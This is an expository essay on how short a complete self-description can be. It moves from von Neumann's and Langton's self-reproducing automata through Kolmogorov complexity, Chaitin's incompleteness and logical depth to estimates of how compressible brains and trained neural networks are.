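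A machine needs extra parts to decode a compressed tape, and the tape has to describe those parts too. Buckley's 2009 machine has 1,281 more body cells than his smaller 2008 machine, but its tape is 14,203 cells shorter, so the denser code saved 12,922 cells overall.

A plan can also be shorter if the parts do more by themselves. Rocha makes this point about genes, which specify only the order of amino acids in a protein. The chain of amino acids then folds into a working shape through its own chemistry, so no gene has to describe the folding.

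Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, used both repetition and more powerful parts to make a self-reproducer that fits in 10 by 15 cells. It is a square loop with a short arm, made of 86 non-blank cells. Eight signals travelling round the loop take the place of a tape. At the junction with the arm, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the loop and the other goes down the arm, so the signals are copied every time the loop uses them.

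The signals act as instructions when they reach the end of the arm. Six each make the arm one cell longer, and the other two together turn it left. One circuit of the signals therefore builds one side and one corner. After four circuits, the arm runs into itself and closes a second loop, with its own set of signals inside. The connection between the loops then breaks, and after 151 steps there is an exact copy of the original.

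At first, no loop seemed able to hold enough instructions for this. Langton started from Edgar Codd's simplified version of von Neumann's machine, in which extending a path by one cell took a sequence six cells long. He made the loop square, which cut the plan to a quarter of its length because the same instructions could build all four sides. The plan was still too long, so he changed the rules of the grid until one signal could do the work of two.

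Eight signals are a very short description of an 86-cell object, but only for a decoder that includes those rules, a table of about 200 entries. Some of what von Neumann would have put on the tape is now in the grid's rules. Langton gives an extreme case, a grid where each cell's next state depends only on whether the sum of its neighbours is odd or even. A single switched-on cell soon becomes five separate ones. The pattern carries no description, and the rule does all the copying. To exclude such cases, Langton required a self-reproducer to direct its own copying and to use its stored information both as instructions and as data to copy, which the loop does.

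Langton's loop is less general than von Neumann's machine, which builds a different machine when given a different tape. Langton dropped the aim of building arbitrary machines and made each signal more powerful by making the set of signals less versatile. Sayama and Nehaniv add that the loop can't pass on viable changes to its offspring, so by von Neumann's standard it replicates but doesn't truly reproduce. Sayama later modified the loop so that it could pass on such changes. These "evoloops", published in 1999, were the first self-reproducers in a cellular automaton to evolve by variation and natural selection.

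## How short a self-description can be

Better coding shortened the tapes of self-reproducing machines from 145,315 cells to 8,920, and a cleverer designer might shorten them further. To find a limit that doesn't depend on the designer's skill, we need a measure of length that covers every possible code.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced the idea independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates it with the first ten billion decimal digits of pi. A code based on how often each digit occurs would need more than 33 billion bits, because all ten digits occur about equally often. But a sender could instead transmit one line containing a formula for pi and an instruction to stop after ten billion digits.

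The definition doesn't include a method for finding the shortest program. Shen (2015) stresses in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that it involves decompression but not compression. A string has a short description if some short input makes the decoder output it, even if nobody ever discovers that input and even if the decoder takes a billion years.

### Changing the decoder

The complexity of a string depends on whether it is measured in Python or Lisp, but the difference has a fixed limit. Shen explains why with the example of a self-extracting archive. Someone who sends a compressed file to a friend without the right software can attach the decompression program. This makes the package longer than the compressed file by the length of that program, whatever the file contains.

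In the same way, any Lisp program becomes a Python program if we put a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of it. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every string x,

complexity of x in Python ≤ complexity of x in Lisp + c.

A Python interpreter written in Lisp limits how much longer a string's shortest Lisp program can be than its shortest Python program, and a Lisp interpreter written in Python gives a similar limit in the other direction. This result is called the invariance theorem. For example, one interpreter for binary lambda calculus is 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits, so a string's complexity in the machine code it is written in can't exceed the string's complexity in binary lambda calculus by much more than 3,064 bits.

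The 3,064 bits are about 0.3 per cent of the length of a million-bit string, but about 12 times the length of the 31-character quine, which is 248 bits long. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so complexity values for short strings depend heavily on the decoder.

The theorem also requires us to choose the decoder before we see the string. Anyone can build a decoder that turns the single bit 1 into the complete works of Shakespeare. The constant for that decoder is large, because a program that simulates it has to contain the complete works in some form.

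### Most strings have no short description

There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−k) − 1 strings shorter than n − k bits. Each of these shorter strings, used as a program, outputs at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2^k strings of n bits have a description more than k bits shorter than themselves.

If k = 10 and the strings are 1,000 bits long, there are 2^1,000 strings but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Bédard points out that the true fractions are even lower, because some short programs never stop, some print strings of the wrong length, and some print the same string as another program.

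Shen imagines a company that claims its software can shrink every sufficiently long file to 90 per cent of its size or less. Of all files a million bits long, the software could shrink fewer than 1 in 2^99,999 by that much. Real compression software is useful only because the files people keep, such as texts and photographs, are very unlike a typical string.

### The redundancy bound

We can now apply this to self-description. Let S be a part-by-part listing of a system, in bits. Suppose the system contains a description D, and a stated decoder turns D into S. Then the decoder's program with D attached is a program that outputs S. If the decoder's program takes c bits, it follows that

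complexity of S ≤ length of D + c.

A system can therefore hold a compact self-description only if it is highly redundant, meaning that its complexity is far below its size.

The counting argument shows that such systems are rare. Suppose the system has a million bits and D has a thousand. There are 2^1,000 possible Ds, and a given decoder turns each into at most one system, so at most 2^1,000 of the 2^1,000,000 possible systems can have a D this short. That is at most one in 2^999,000, a number with about 300,000 digits.

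The bound is the same whether D is inside the system or outside it, so as far as length is concerned, describing oneself is hardly more difficult than describing something else. Any system with a short description can be extended into a larger one that contains its own description. The designer adds D to the system and changes the decoder so that it outputs D first and then the original system.

The bound also clarifies von Neumann's remark that the description of a machine is as complex as the machine. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, proved that running a program can't produce anything much more complex than the program itself, so S is at most slightly more complex than D. Conversely, a program that has S can extract D if it knows where D starts and how long it is, which takes about 40 bits for a million-bit system. Von Neumann was therefore right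 in the sense that D and S have nearly the same complexity, although D can be a thousand times shorter than S.

If D is the shortest possible description, it will look like a record of coin tosses, because any pattern in it would allow a shorter description. Chaitin compares this to the known fact that the most informative messages have the least redundancy and look like noise.

### A million bits from a thousand

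The counting argument allows up to 2^1,000 systems of a million bits each to have a thousand-bit self-description, and it is easy to build that many. Let D be any string of 1,000 bits. The decoder outputs D, followed by 999,000 more bits that it computes from D.

For a definite example, write D as a row of 1,000 cells and treat the two ends as neighbours, so that the row forms a ring. Make each new row from the last by a single rule, that a cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise 0. Here is a miniature version with eight cells and three further rows:

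| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| D | 00010000 |
| 1 | 00101000 |
| 2 | 01000100 |
| 3 | 10101010 |

The miniature system is all 32 bits, and its first eight bits describe the whole. In the full version, D and 999 further rows make exactly a million bits. If `r` is a list of the thousand bits of D, the decoder is 89 characters of Python:

```
for i in range(1000):print(*r,sep='',end='');r=[r[j-1]^r[(j+1)%1000]for j in range(1000)]
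```

This system contains a complete and exact description of itself that is a thousandth of its size. The decoder avoids the regress as von Neumann's copier does, by copying D. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) makes the general point that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, although it can contain an algorithmic representation of itself.

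Storing the decoder in the system as well would change little. Its 89 characters take 712 bits. Even with two copies, as in a quine, the description would grow only to about 2,400 bits, and the system would still be about four hundred times longer.

### What is left of the size argument

The size argument holds only if a memory could have any contents. In the million-bit system it can't, because the first thousand bits determine the rest. The popular version of the argument is therefore wrong, because finiteness alone doesn't rule out a complete self-description.

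But the system's other 999,000 bits can't hold anything that isn't already implicit in D. If someone changes one of them, the description becomes wrong, and correcting it takes about 20 bits to record which of the million positions has changed. A few such corrections take little space, but a list of 50,000 would be as long as the whole system. If someone fills half the memory with 500,000 unpredictable bits, such as the noise from a camera sensor, no exact description can be much shorter than 500,000 bits. The size argument is still correct for a system that uses all its memory for unrelated facts.

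The passage of time adds much less to the length of a description than new information does. If a system follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, its starting state and the number of steps since then determine its present state. A count of up to a trillion steps takes 40 bits. So even a constantly changing state can have a short description, provided the changes come from the system's own rules. The description must also include any unpredictable input, unless the system later erases all of that input's effects. Counting alone can't establish whether brains and trained networks have enough redundancy for a short description, because that depends on how they develop and what they store.

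### Proving that a description is the shortest

A system might hold the shortest description of itself but be unable to prove that it is the shortest. This follows from Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which concerns formal theories.

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a program to check any proof. Standard set theory, which is strong enough for most of mathematics, is an example. A program can list all of a theory's theorems by going through every possible text in order of length and printing the conclusion of each valid proof. The complexity of the theory is the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems.

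Bédard suggests 5,000 bits as a possible figure for set theory. Suppose this is right, and suppose set theory proves of some particular string that its complexity is greater than 10,000 bits. Then we could write this program:

> List the theorems until one of them has the form "the complexity of y is greater than 10,000". Then print y.

The program needs 5,000 bits to list the theorems, a few dozen for the number 10,000, and perhaps 1,000 for the rest of the instructions, so it is about 6,000 bits long. But it prints y, which according to the theorem has no program of 10,000 bits or fewer. So the theorem is false, and a theory that proves only true statements can't prove it.

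This argument works for any theory and any number sufficiently larger than the theory's complexity. Each theory therefore has a bound, set by its own complexity, and can't prove that any specific string is more complex than that bound, even though nearly all long strings are. Shen estimates that the bound is at most about 100,000 bits for the most natural choices of theory and decoder. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly more complex than that, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

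The proof is based on an old paradox, in which the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" seems to describe that number in 19 syllables. The proof replaces "described" with "printed by a program", and the contradiction shows that the search in the program above can never succeed. It also follows that no program can calculate the complexity of every string, because otherwise a short program could find and print a very complex string.

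*Elegant Lisp Programs*, a December 1996 lecture by Chaitin, gives an unusually concrete example of how a theory's size limits what it can prove. Chaitin calls a Lisp expression elegant if no smaller expression has the same value. He wrote a 410-character wrapper for any theory, in a Lisp dialect he had designed for the purpose. The wrapper measures the theory, adds 410 to get the size of the whole expression, and searches for a proof in the theory that some larger expression is elegant. If it found one, it would compute that expression's value and return it. A smaller expression would then have the same value as an elegant one, which is impossible. So a theory of N characters can't prove that any expression longer than N + 410 characters is elegant.

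This expression needs only one fact about itself, its size. Chaitin remarks that this is much easier than the self-reference in Gödel's proof, because a program's size takes up very little room inside the program.

A self-describing system can reason only with a theory that it contains, so its shortest description can't be much shorter than the theory's. If it is much longer, the theory can't prove that it is the shortest. Only a system that consists of little more than its theory might be able to prove that no shorter description of itself exists.

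The restriction does little practical harm. The system can still check that D is correct by running the decoder and comparing the result with itself, if it has enough time and space. It can establish that D is compact, since a thousand is less than a million. It can also search for a shorter description by running every shorter program, but in general it can't finish that search, because some of those programs will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Adding the statement "D is the shortest description" as an axiom would gain little. Chaitin showed that proving an n-bit string incompressible takes about n bits of axioms, so the axiom would have to be about as long as D.

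### How long a short description takes to unfold

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a short description may be useless if decoding it takes too long. Kolmogorov noted this deficiency in 1965, according to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023). In a 1981 talk he gave the example of old mathematical tables, which often printed fewer values and added a rule for working out those in between. This made the tables shorter but slower to use.

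This trade-off can be extreme. With a time limit of, say, 10^100 steps, programs shorter than a million bits can't print every million-bit string, because there are fewer such programs than strings. Let x be the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that none of them prints within the limit. A short program can find x by running every program shorter than a million bits for 10^100 steps and checking which strings don't appear. So x has a very short description, but every description that unfolds within 10^100 steps is at least as long as x. A designer could build a system from x and the short program that finds it. The system would then contain a compact description of itself, but unfolding it would take more than 10^100 steps, which is too many for anyone to ever carry out.

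A longer time limit wouldn't remove the problem. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) describes a series of ever longer strings for which the running time of the shortest programs grows faster than any computable function.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the time needed to compute an object from a short description. He first considered using the running time of the shortest program. That measure is unstable, because a program one bit longer might be far faster, and a tiny change in the string could make it the shortest. Bennett's 2012 post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* gives a better definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Any fast explanation of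 the object therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

Random strings are shallow because a program can print one quickly from a copy, and the copy can't be shortened. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett suggests that the second million digits of pi may be deep. They look random but have a short description, and the obvious way to produce them from it is to compute the first two million digits and discard the first million.

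"May be" is necessary because there could be a shortcut. Shortcuts are easy to overlook, as the million-bit system shows. Suppose D were followed by the 999 rows that begin 2^100 steps later, instead of the next 999. The decoder would need only a few more characters. Computing all the rows in between would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second, so the new system seems very deep.

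In fact it is shallow. In the miniature table, the original rule gives row 2 directly from D if we compare the cells two places to the left and right instead of the immediate neighbours. The same method works for a jump of any power of two. On a ring of 1,000 cells, 2^100 places is the same as 376 places, so one step with neighbours 376 places away gives the row that seemed to need 40 trillion years. The decoder can then compute the other 998 rows as before. An object is deep only if all comparably short programs for it are slow, so having one slow program doesn't make it deep.

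Finding an object's short description from the object itself can also be computationally difficult. Bennett calls such objects cryptic. A description could generate a system quickly and still be extremely hard to discover from the finished system.

### Separating regularities from incidental detail

A system full of unpredictable data has no short exact description, but it can have a short description of its regularities. Kolmogorov suggested separating the regularities from the unpredictable data with a two-part description. The first part describes a set of strings that share some structure, and the second gives the position of the actual string in an ordered list of that set. If the set has 2^m members, the second part takes m bits.

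Semenov and colleagues explain this with a biased coin that lands heads twice as often as tails. Suppose someone tosses it a million times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The table gives the approximate lengths of three descriptions of the record, leaving out fixed overhead.

| Set in the first part | First part (bits) | Second part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all strings of a million bits | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
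| those with the same number of ones as the record | 40 | 918,000 | 918,000 |
| the record alone | 918,000 | 0 | 918,000 |

The first row leaves out the bias. The second and third are equally short overall, but the third puts every toss into the first part, including the accidents. The best division has the shortest first part among those that reach the minimum total. Here that part takes 40 bits and contains everything systematic about the record. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) calls the length of this first part the string's sophistication. A string of zeros and a string of fair coin tosses both have very low sophistication, although their complexities are at opposite extremes.

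An exact description of a million-bit machine with a 1,000-bit program and a memory full of camera noise takes nearly a million bits. It takes little more than a thousand bits to say that the machine runs this program and that the rest of its memory may hold anything, and the machine has plenty of room for that statement. The shorter description covers a class of machines, so a decoder can't reconstruct this particular machine from it, but it may be all that an engineer needs. Bennett makes a similar distinction for genomes. Some of the sequence is there because the organism needs it, but a sizeable fraction records "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way. For instance, proteins that seem to do the same job in different species differ by several per cent.

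Mathematics alone doesn't settle where regularity ends and detail begins. The set of everything that 1,000-bit programs can print within some generous time limit has a very short definition and at most 2^1,000 members. If a 1,000-bit program prints a system within that limit, the system belongs to the set, and picking it out takes at most 1,000 bits. Defining the set and then picking out the system takes about as many bits as the program, so this counts as an excellent two-part description. But the first part, the set's definition, contains nothing specific to the system, so the description treats everything in the program as incidental detail.

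*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that all strings in the physical world allow this kind of empty first part. According to a theorem that Semenov and colleagues discuss, a string needs a long first part only if its short descriptions take astronomically long to decode. The usual remedy, the minimum description length principle, restricts the first part to a class of models chosen in advance, such as coins with different biases. What counts as a regularity of a system then depends on that choice, much as the length of a short description depends on the decoder.

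## Whether a brain or a trained network has a short description

In the 1948 lecture that described his self-reproducing machine, von Neumann suggested that part of the human brain might have no description simpler than its own wiring. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had modelled neurons as switches that either fire or stay silent. They had proved that for any behaviour a person can describe completely and unambiguously in words, some finite network of these switches can produce it. Von Neumann thought this refuted the claim that no mechanism could do what a brain does. The proof left open whether people can put everything a brain does into words.

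His example was recognizing a triangle. A figure with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also see triangles that have curved sides, have gaps, or consist only of shading. Each new case makes the description longer. Recognizing triangles is also only a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see that things look alike. He saw no basis for saying whether a full account of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes or millions.

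Von Neumann suggested that the only practical way to say what a visual analogy is might be to list the connections of the visual brain. He wrote that it was "not at all certain" that "a real object might not constitute the simplest description of itself". A year later he estimated that about a fifth of the brain deals with vision, so some 2 billion switches do nothing but organize pictures.

### What Gödel made of the argument

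In the 1949 lectures, von Neumann also gave a reason to expect this. He said that a verbal account of what a machine does is shorter than the machine's complete diagram if the machine is simple, but longer if it is very complicated. He credited the idea to the logician Kurt Gödel, though he admitted that he was twisting Gödel's theorem a little. In his version, the description of an object belongs to a higher logical type than the object and is therefore infinitely longer.

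Burks, who was editing the lectures, knew of no such theorem and wrote to Gödel to ask what von Neumann could have meant. Burks offered two guesses, but both seemed to support the opposite conclusion. One was Gödel's method of giving every formula a number. Some of these numbers have descriptions shorter than the formula itself, which is how a formula can refer to itself. The other was a 1936 result that some theorems have enormously shorter proofs in a stronger system one level up.

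Gödel replied that he had never discussed the matter with von Neumann and could only guess. He thought the theorem was probably his result that a language can't define truth for its own sentences. He agreed that this theorem means describing what a mechanism does can take more abstract terms than describing the mechanism. But he said this "implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", and the description of the behaviour could easily be shorter.

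He then suggested a better argument, based on the universal Turing machine. The machine's table is finite, but no procedure can predict everything the machine will do. A complete description of its behaviour would have to go through the cases one at a time, without end. Gödel pointed out that this assumes a complete description must let a reader work out every answer. On that assumption, the universal machine could be the limiting case of the trend von Neumann conjectured among finite machines, in which describing the behaviour takes more and more space compared with describing the parts.

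The trend is plausible. For example, a device with 100 on-off inputs might contain only a few hundred switches, but a table of its responses to every possible input would have more than 10^30 rows.

However, the wiring diagram, together with a program that simulates it, determines every response just as a table of cases does. The shortest description of the behaviour therefore can't be much longer than the diagram, and von Neumann's comparison holds only for verbal definitions and lists of cases. Neither he nor Gödel ruled out a description much shorter than the diagram. The counting argument shows that most possible networks have no shorter description, but it doesn't show this for brains, which aren't drawn at random from all possible networks.

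### Simon's reasons to expect redundancy

The American social scientist Herbert Simon was more hopeful in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He accepted that a structure is its own simplest description if no part of it can be inferred from any other part, but he listed several kinds of redundancy that complex systems tend to have.

Many systems consist of a few kinds of subsystem, repeated. Many are also "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts interact strongly within their own group and only weakly with the rest. In a system of 1,000 parts, a full table of interactions has 499,500 entries, one for each pair. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, and one number is enough to describe the weak interaction between any two groups, the table needs only 9,450 entries. If the groups also come in just five kinds, about 5,300 entries are enough, including a label for each group.

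Simon also distinguished state descriptions from process descriptions. A state description of a circle is "all the points at a given distance from a given point", while a process description gives the steps for drawing one with a compass. *The Architecture of Complexity* counts blueprints and chemical formulas as state descriptions. Recipes and equations of motion describe processes, and they are often much shorter than a list of the states they lead to.

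At the end of the paper, Simon applied this to organisms. He wrote that a many-celled organism uses a process description, "a genetically encoded program", even to describe itself. This differs from von Neumann's answer. The wiring of the visual brain may be the shortest description of what the visual brain does, but an embryo grows without using a wiring diagram.

### The genome and the wiring in bits

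DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits. A human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Lillicrap and Kording use this ceiling in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), but they expect the true figure to be much lower because the genome is highly redundant and acts through some 20,000 genes, most of which have nothing specifically to do with brains. They add that nobody knows how much the non-coding stretches contribute.

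The brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on common estimates, around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. If we list the synapses grouped by sending neuron, each entry must include the receiving neuron, which takes about 36 bits, and the strength of the connection.

Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many bits it takes to describe a synapse's strength. They studied a tiny block of rat brain and looked for places where one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses in each pair should have had the same history of signals, and they turned out to be almost the same size. From the small differences between them, the researchers calculated that synapses could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A real synapse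 may record less information than its size allows.

Each entry therefore takes about 41 bits, and the whole list about 4 × 10^15 bits. The list leaves out the chemistry inside each cell, so a full record of the brain's state would be longer. In 1949 von Neumann quoted an estimate of 10^16 bits for the memory of the nervous system, but he declined to defend it and said nobody knew where the memory was.

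The list is nearly 700,000 times longer than the genome. Put differently, there is one bit of DNA for about every 17,000 synapses. The gap is much smaller, or absent, in animals with fewer neurons. This table counts only which neuron connects to which, without the strengths:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring list (bits) | Genome (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 | about 60,000 | 200 million |
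| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | about 850 million | about 300 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | about 3.6 × 10^15 | 6 billion |

A worm's genome could hold a list of the worm's neural connections thousands of times over. A fly's genome is about three times too short to hold such a list, though ordinary compression might make it fit. The human genome is far too short for an explicit list, so anything it specifies about the wiring must take the form of rules.

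### Generating a large network from a small one

Zador (2019) called this constraint the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning*. He argued that most animal behaviour is innate, and that animals learn quickly because they start life with highly structured wiring. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives the examples of mice that react to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. If Zador is right, the rules in the genome have to produce circuits that already work, not just a brain of roughly the right shape.

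Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried this with artificial neural networks. These are programs made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, which training adjusts. The researchers gave each unit of a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, which stood for the genome, took the labels of two units and returned the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units produced all the weights of the large network.

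Two layers of 1,000 units have a million connections between them. Ten bits are enough to label each unit in a layer, so the small network needs 20 inputs to identify the two units that a connection joins. With 30 units in the middle and one output, it has 630 weights, about 1,600 times fewer than the network it generates.

The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the large network learns a task, as an animal does during its life. The outer loop, like evolution, adjusts the small network so that the next large network starts with better weights. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and before any training the generated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. The generated networks were also better at learning new tasks, but only on harder problems. Shuvaev and colleagues think the bottleneck causes this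 by favouring simple, reusable circuit patterns.

The compression is lossy. The small network generates weights that perform the task, but not the same weights that ordinary training would have found. It therefore describes the network it generates exactly, and any separately trained network only approximately. The experiment makes it plausible that a genome could specify a capable newborn brain using a tiny fraction of the bits needed to list its wiring, but it doesn't measure how compressible any real brain is.

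### Regularity in mapped brains

Wiring maps of real brains give more direct evidence. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the whole brain of a fruit fly. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel et al., 2024) sorts that brain's neurons into more than 8,400 types and compares the map with part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses nearly always appeared in the second fly too, while weaker ones often did not.

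Simon described this kind of redundancy, but the fly has less of it than a crystal or a row of alternating digits, with only about 16 neurons per type on average. A list of types and their strong connections would be much shorter than the full map, and it would leave out the weak connections, which differ from one fly to the next.

For the visual brain of a mammal, the best evidence comes from the MICrONS project, which in 2025 published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 500 million synapses. The team had also recorded the responses of many of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons that respond to similar things connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict. This is a general rule about the kind of tissue von Neumann was discussing, but it only makes some connections more likely than others, so an exact description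 would still have to specify which of the likely ones exist.

### What an adult brain adds to its genome

A genome is not a complete description of an adult brain, partly because decoding it requires a living egg cell in a suitable environment. The length of this decoder is hard to measure because the genome also encodes many of the cell's parts.

Development also involves chance. Small random differences in how molecules move and how nerve fibres grow can determine which of two neighbouring cells a fibre reaches, and even genetically identical animals end up with different wiring. An exact description of a brain has to include the lasting effects of every such chance event.

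A description of the brain would also have to include everything the animal has learned. Lillicrap and Kording give the example that adults know balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. Nobody is born knowing these facts, and no general principle implies them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte each, that would be 240 billion bits, or 40 times the capacity of the genome.

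It is uncertain whether people could take in that much. Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated in *The unbearable slowness of being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and English text carries roughly one bit per character because it is so predictable. Over eighty years of sixteen-hour days, 10 bits a second comes to about 17 billion bits, or 70 kilobytes for each of the 30,000 categories. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the figure leaves out the constant unconscious control of posture and movement.

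The rate measures what comes out in behaviour rather than what goes in through the senses, and this matters more for the description length of a brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second. Over a lifetime that comes to about 400 times the size of the entire wiring list, so the brain can't keep it all. Nobody knows how much of it has a lasting effect on synapses.

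These figures allow a wide range of description lengths. If only a genome's worth of rules and some tens of billions of bits of experience mattered, an adult brain would have a description more than 100,000 times shorter than its wiring list. If chance and incidental experience have set most synapses independently, no exact description is much shorter than the list. In either case, what a person knows could in principle have a short description, since even 240 billion bits is about 17,000 times less than the wiring list.

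### Trained networks, where every part is known

Nobody can yet read out a brain's wiring list, but anyone with an artificial network's file can read every weight and repeat any experiment. Lillicrap and Kording therefore used artificial networks to ask what a short description of a brain could look like.

They pointed out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The code specifies the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the learning rule (how each error changes the weights). Students understand all three. After training, the network has millions of weights, and in 2019 nobody could say how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

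They proposed a good test of whether anyone has found a compact account of a trained network. The account should let a programmer write the network directly, without training it. Tic-tac-toe passes, since three rules are enough for a player never to lose, although there are 255,168 possible games. Go fails so far. People have long written instructional books about it, but no known set of rules comes close to matching how well the trained networks play.

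The instructions are much longer if they have to include the training data. OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, is a convenient example because its code, data and weights are all public. The sizes below are for the version with 13 billion weights, based on four bytes per token (the word fragments that the model reads) and a generous ten megabytes for the code.

| Part | Size | Bits |
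|---|---|---|
| Training code | 10 megabytes | 80 million |
| Main training text | about 3.9 trillion tokens | about 125 trillion |
| Weights | 13 billion at 16 bits each | about 210 billion |

The code alone is about 2,600 times shorter than the weights, but the full recipe, code and text together, is about 600 times longer. Even if a compressor shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the recipe would be about 60 times as long as the weights. The recipe is therefore not a compact description of this model's weights, and storing the model exactly takes less space with the weights file than with the recipe.

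If the decoder already has the training text, however, the code and a short record of the random choices made during training are nearly enough to describe the network. They may not reproduce it exactly, because large computers don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. Such a decoder is a realistic version of the one with the complete works of Shakespeare built in. When engineers say they know how a model came about, they are usually treating the data as given.

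A large number of possibilities doesn't imply a long description. Lillicrap and Kording argued that networks that play Go well reflect the complexity of the game, which has about 10^1600 reasonably likely games, but the rules fit on a page and generate all of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself. The rules, the learning code and the random seed therefore come close to an exact description of its weights, and they are far shorter than the weights. Recovering the weights from that description requires repeating the whole training run. The network may be deep in Bennett's sense, meaning that it has a short description but none that is both short and quick to run. The short description also doesn't help anyone understand why the network prefers one move to another.

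Photographs and books are different, because we know of no short program that generates them. A network that has memorized facts about the world can't have an exact description shorter than those facts. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest for such networks, and it applies to brains for the same reason.

A description can be shorter if it only has to capture roughly what a network does. Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers could not readily get networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 400 kilobytes. The small network does roughly what the large one does but doesn't record the large one's weights, and people can't read the small network either.

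### When training shortens the description

A network's description can also get shorter during training, although its number of weights stays the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses an effect called grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples, then suddenly starts to get new examples right as well.

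Researchers often use small arithmetic tables to study whether a trained network has a short description. One example is addition on a clock with 97 hours, where 96 + 2 is 1. The complete table has 9,409 entries, and storing each answer separately takes about 62,000 bits. A one-line program can compute any entry by adding the two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. DeMoss and colleagues (2024), cited in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that measures of a network's complexity usually fall when it switches from storing the answers to computing them.

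The number of weights is a poor guide to description length, since two networks of equal size can differ greatly in how compressible they are. Clock arithmetic has a short rule for a network to find, but a language model has also learned facts, such as the year a minor treaty was signed, that no amount of further training can reduce to something simpler.

### The search for a readable account

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network produces its outputs from its weights and internal activity. They have made a good deal of progress since 2019. One long-standing obstacle was that many of a network's units, or neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in a vision model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have more concepts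 to represent than neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this was largely a misreading of the evidence. In a vision model called InceptionV1, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons have concise descriptions that help predict when they will be active.

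If this holds up, each part of a network is simpler than most researchers feared, but the whole may still take a long time to describe. Suppose a model has half a million neurons and each needs a hundred characters. The descriptions would be about as long as a hundred novels. At 400 million bits, they would still be about 500 times shorter than 13 billion weights, so they would count as compact. But nobody could rebuild the weights from them, and a reader who finished them all might not remember how the first ones fitted in.

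Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a middle level of description would solve this problem for brains. The gas laws can be short because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They thought summaries might predict something limited, such as eye movements, but did not think a short one could work where the brain's task depends on many facts about the world. This seems right for a summary that has to reproduce the brain's performance, but it is less clear for one that only has to explain how the brain stores and uses such facts.

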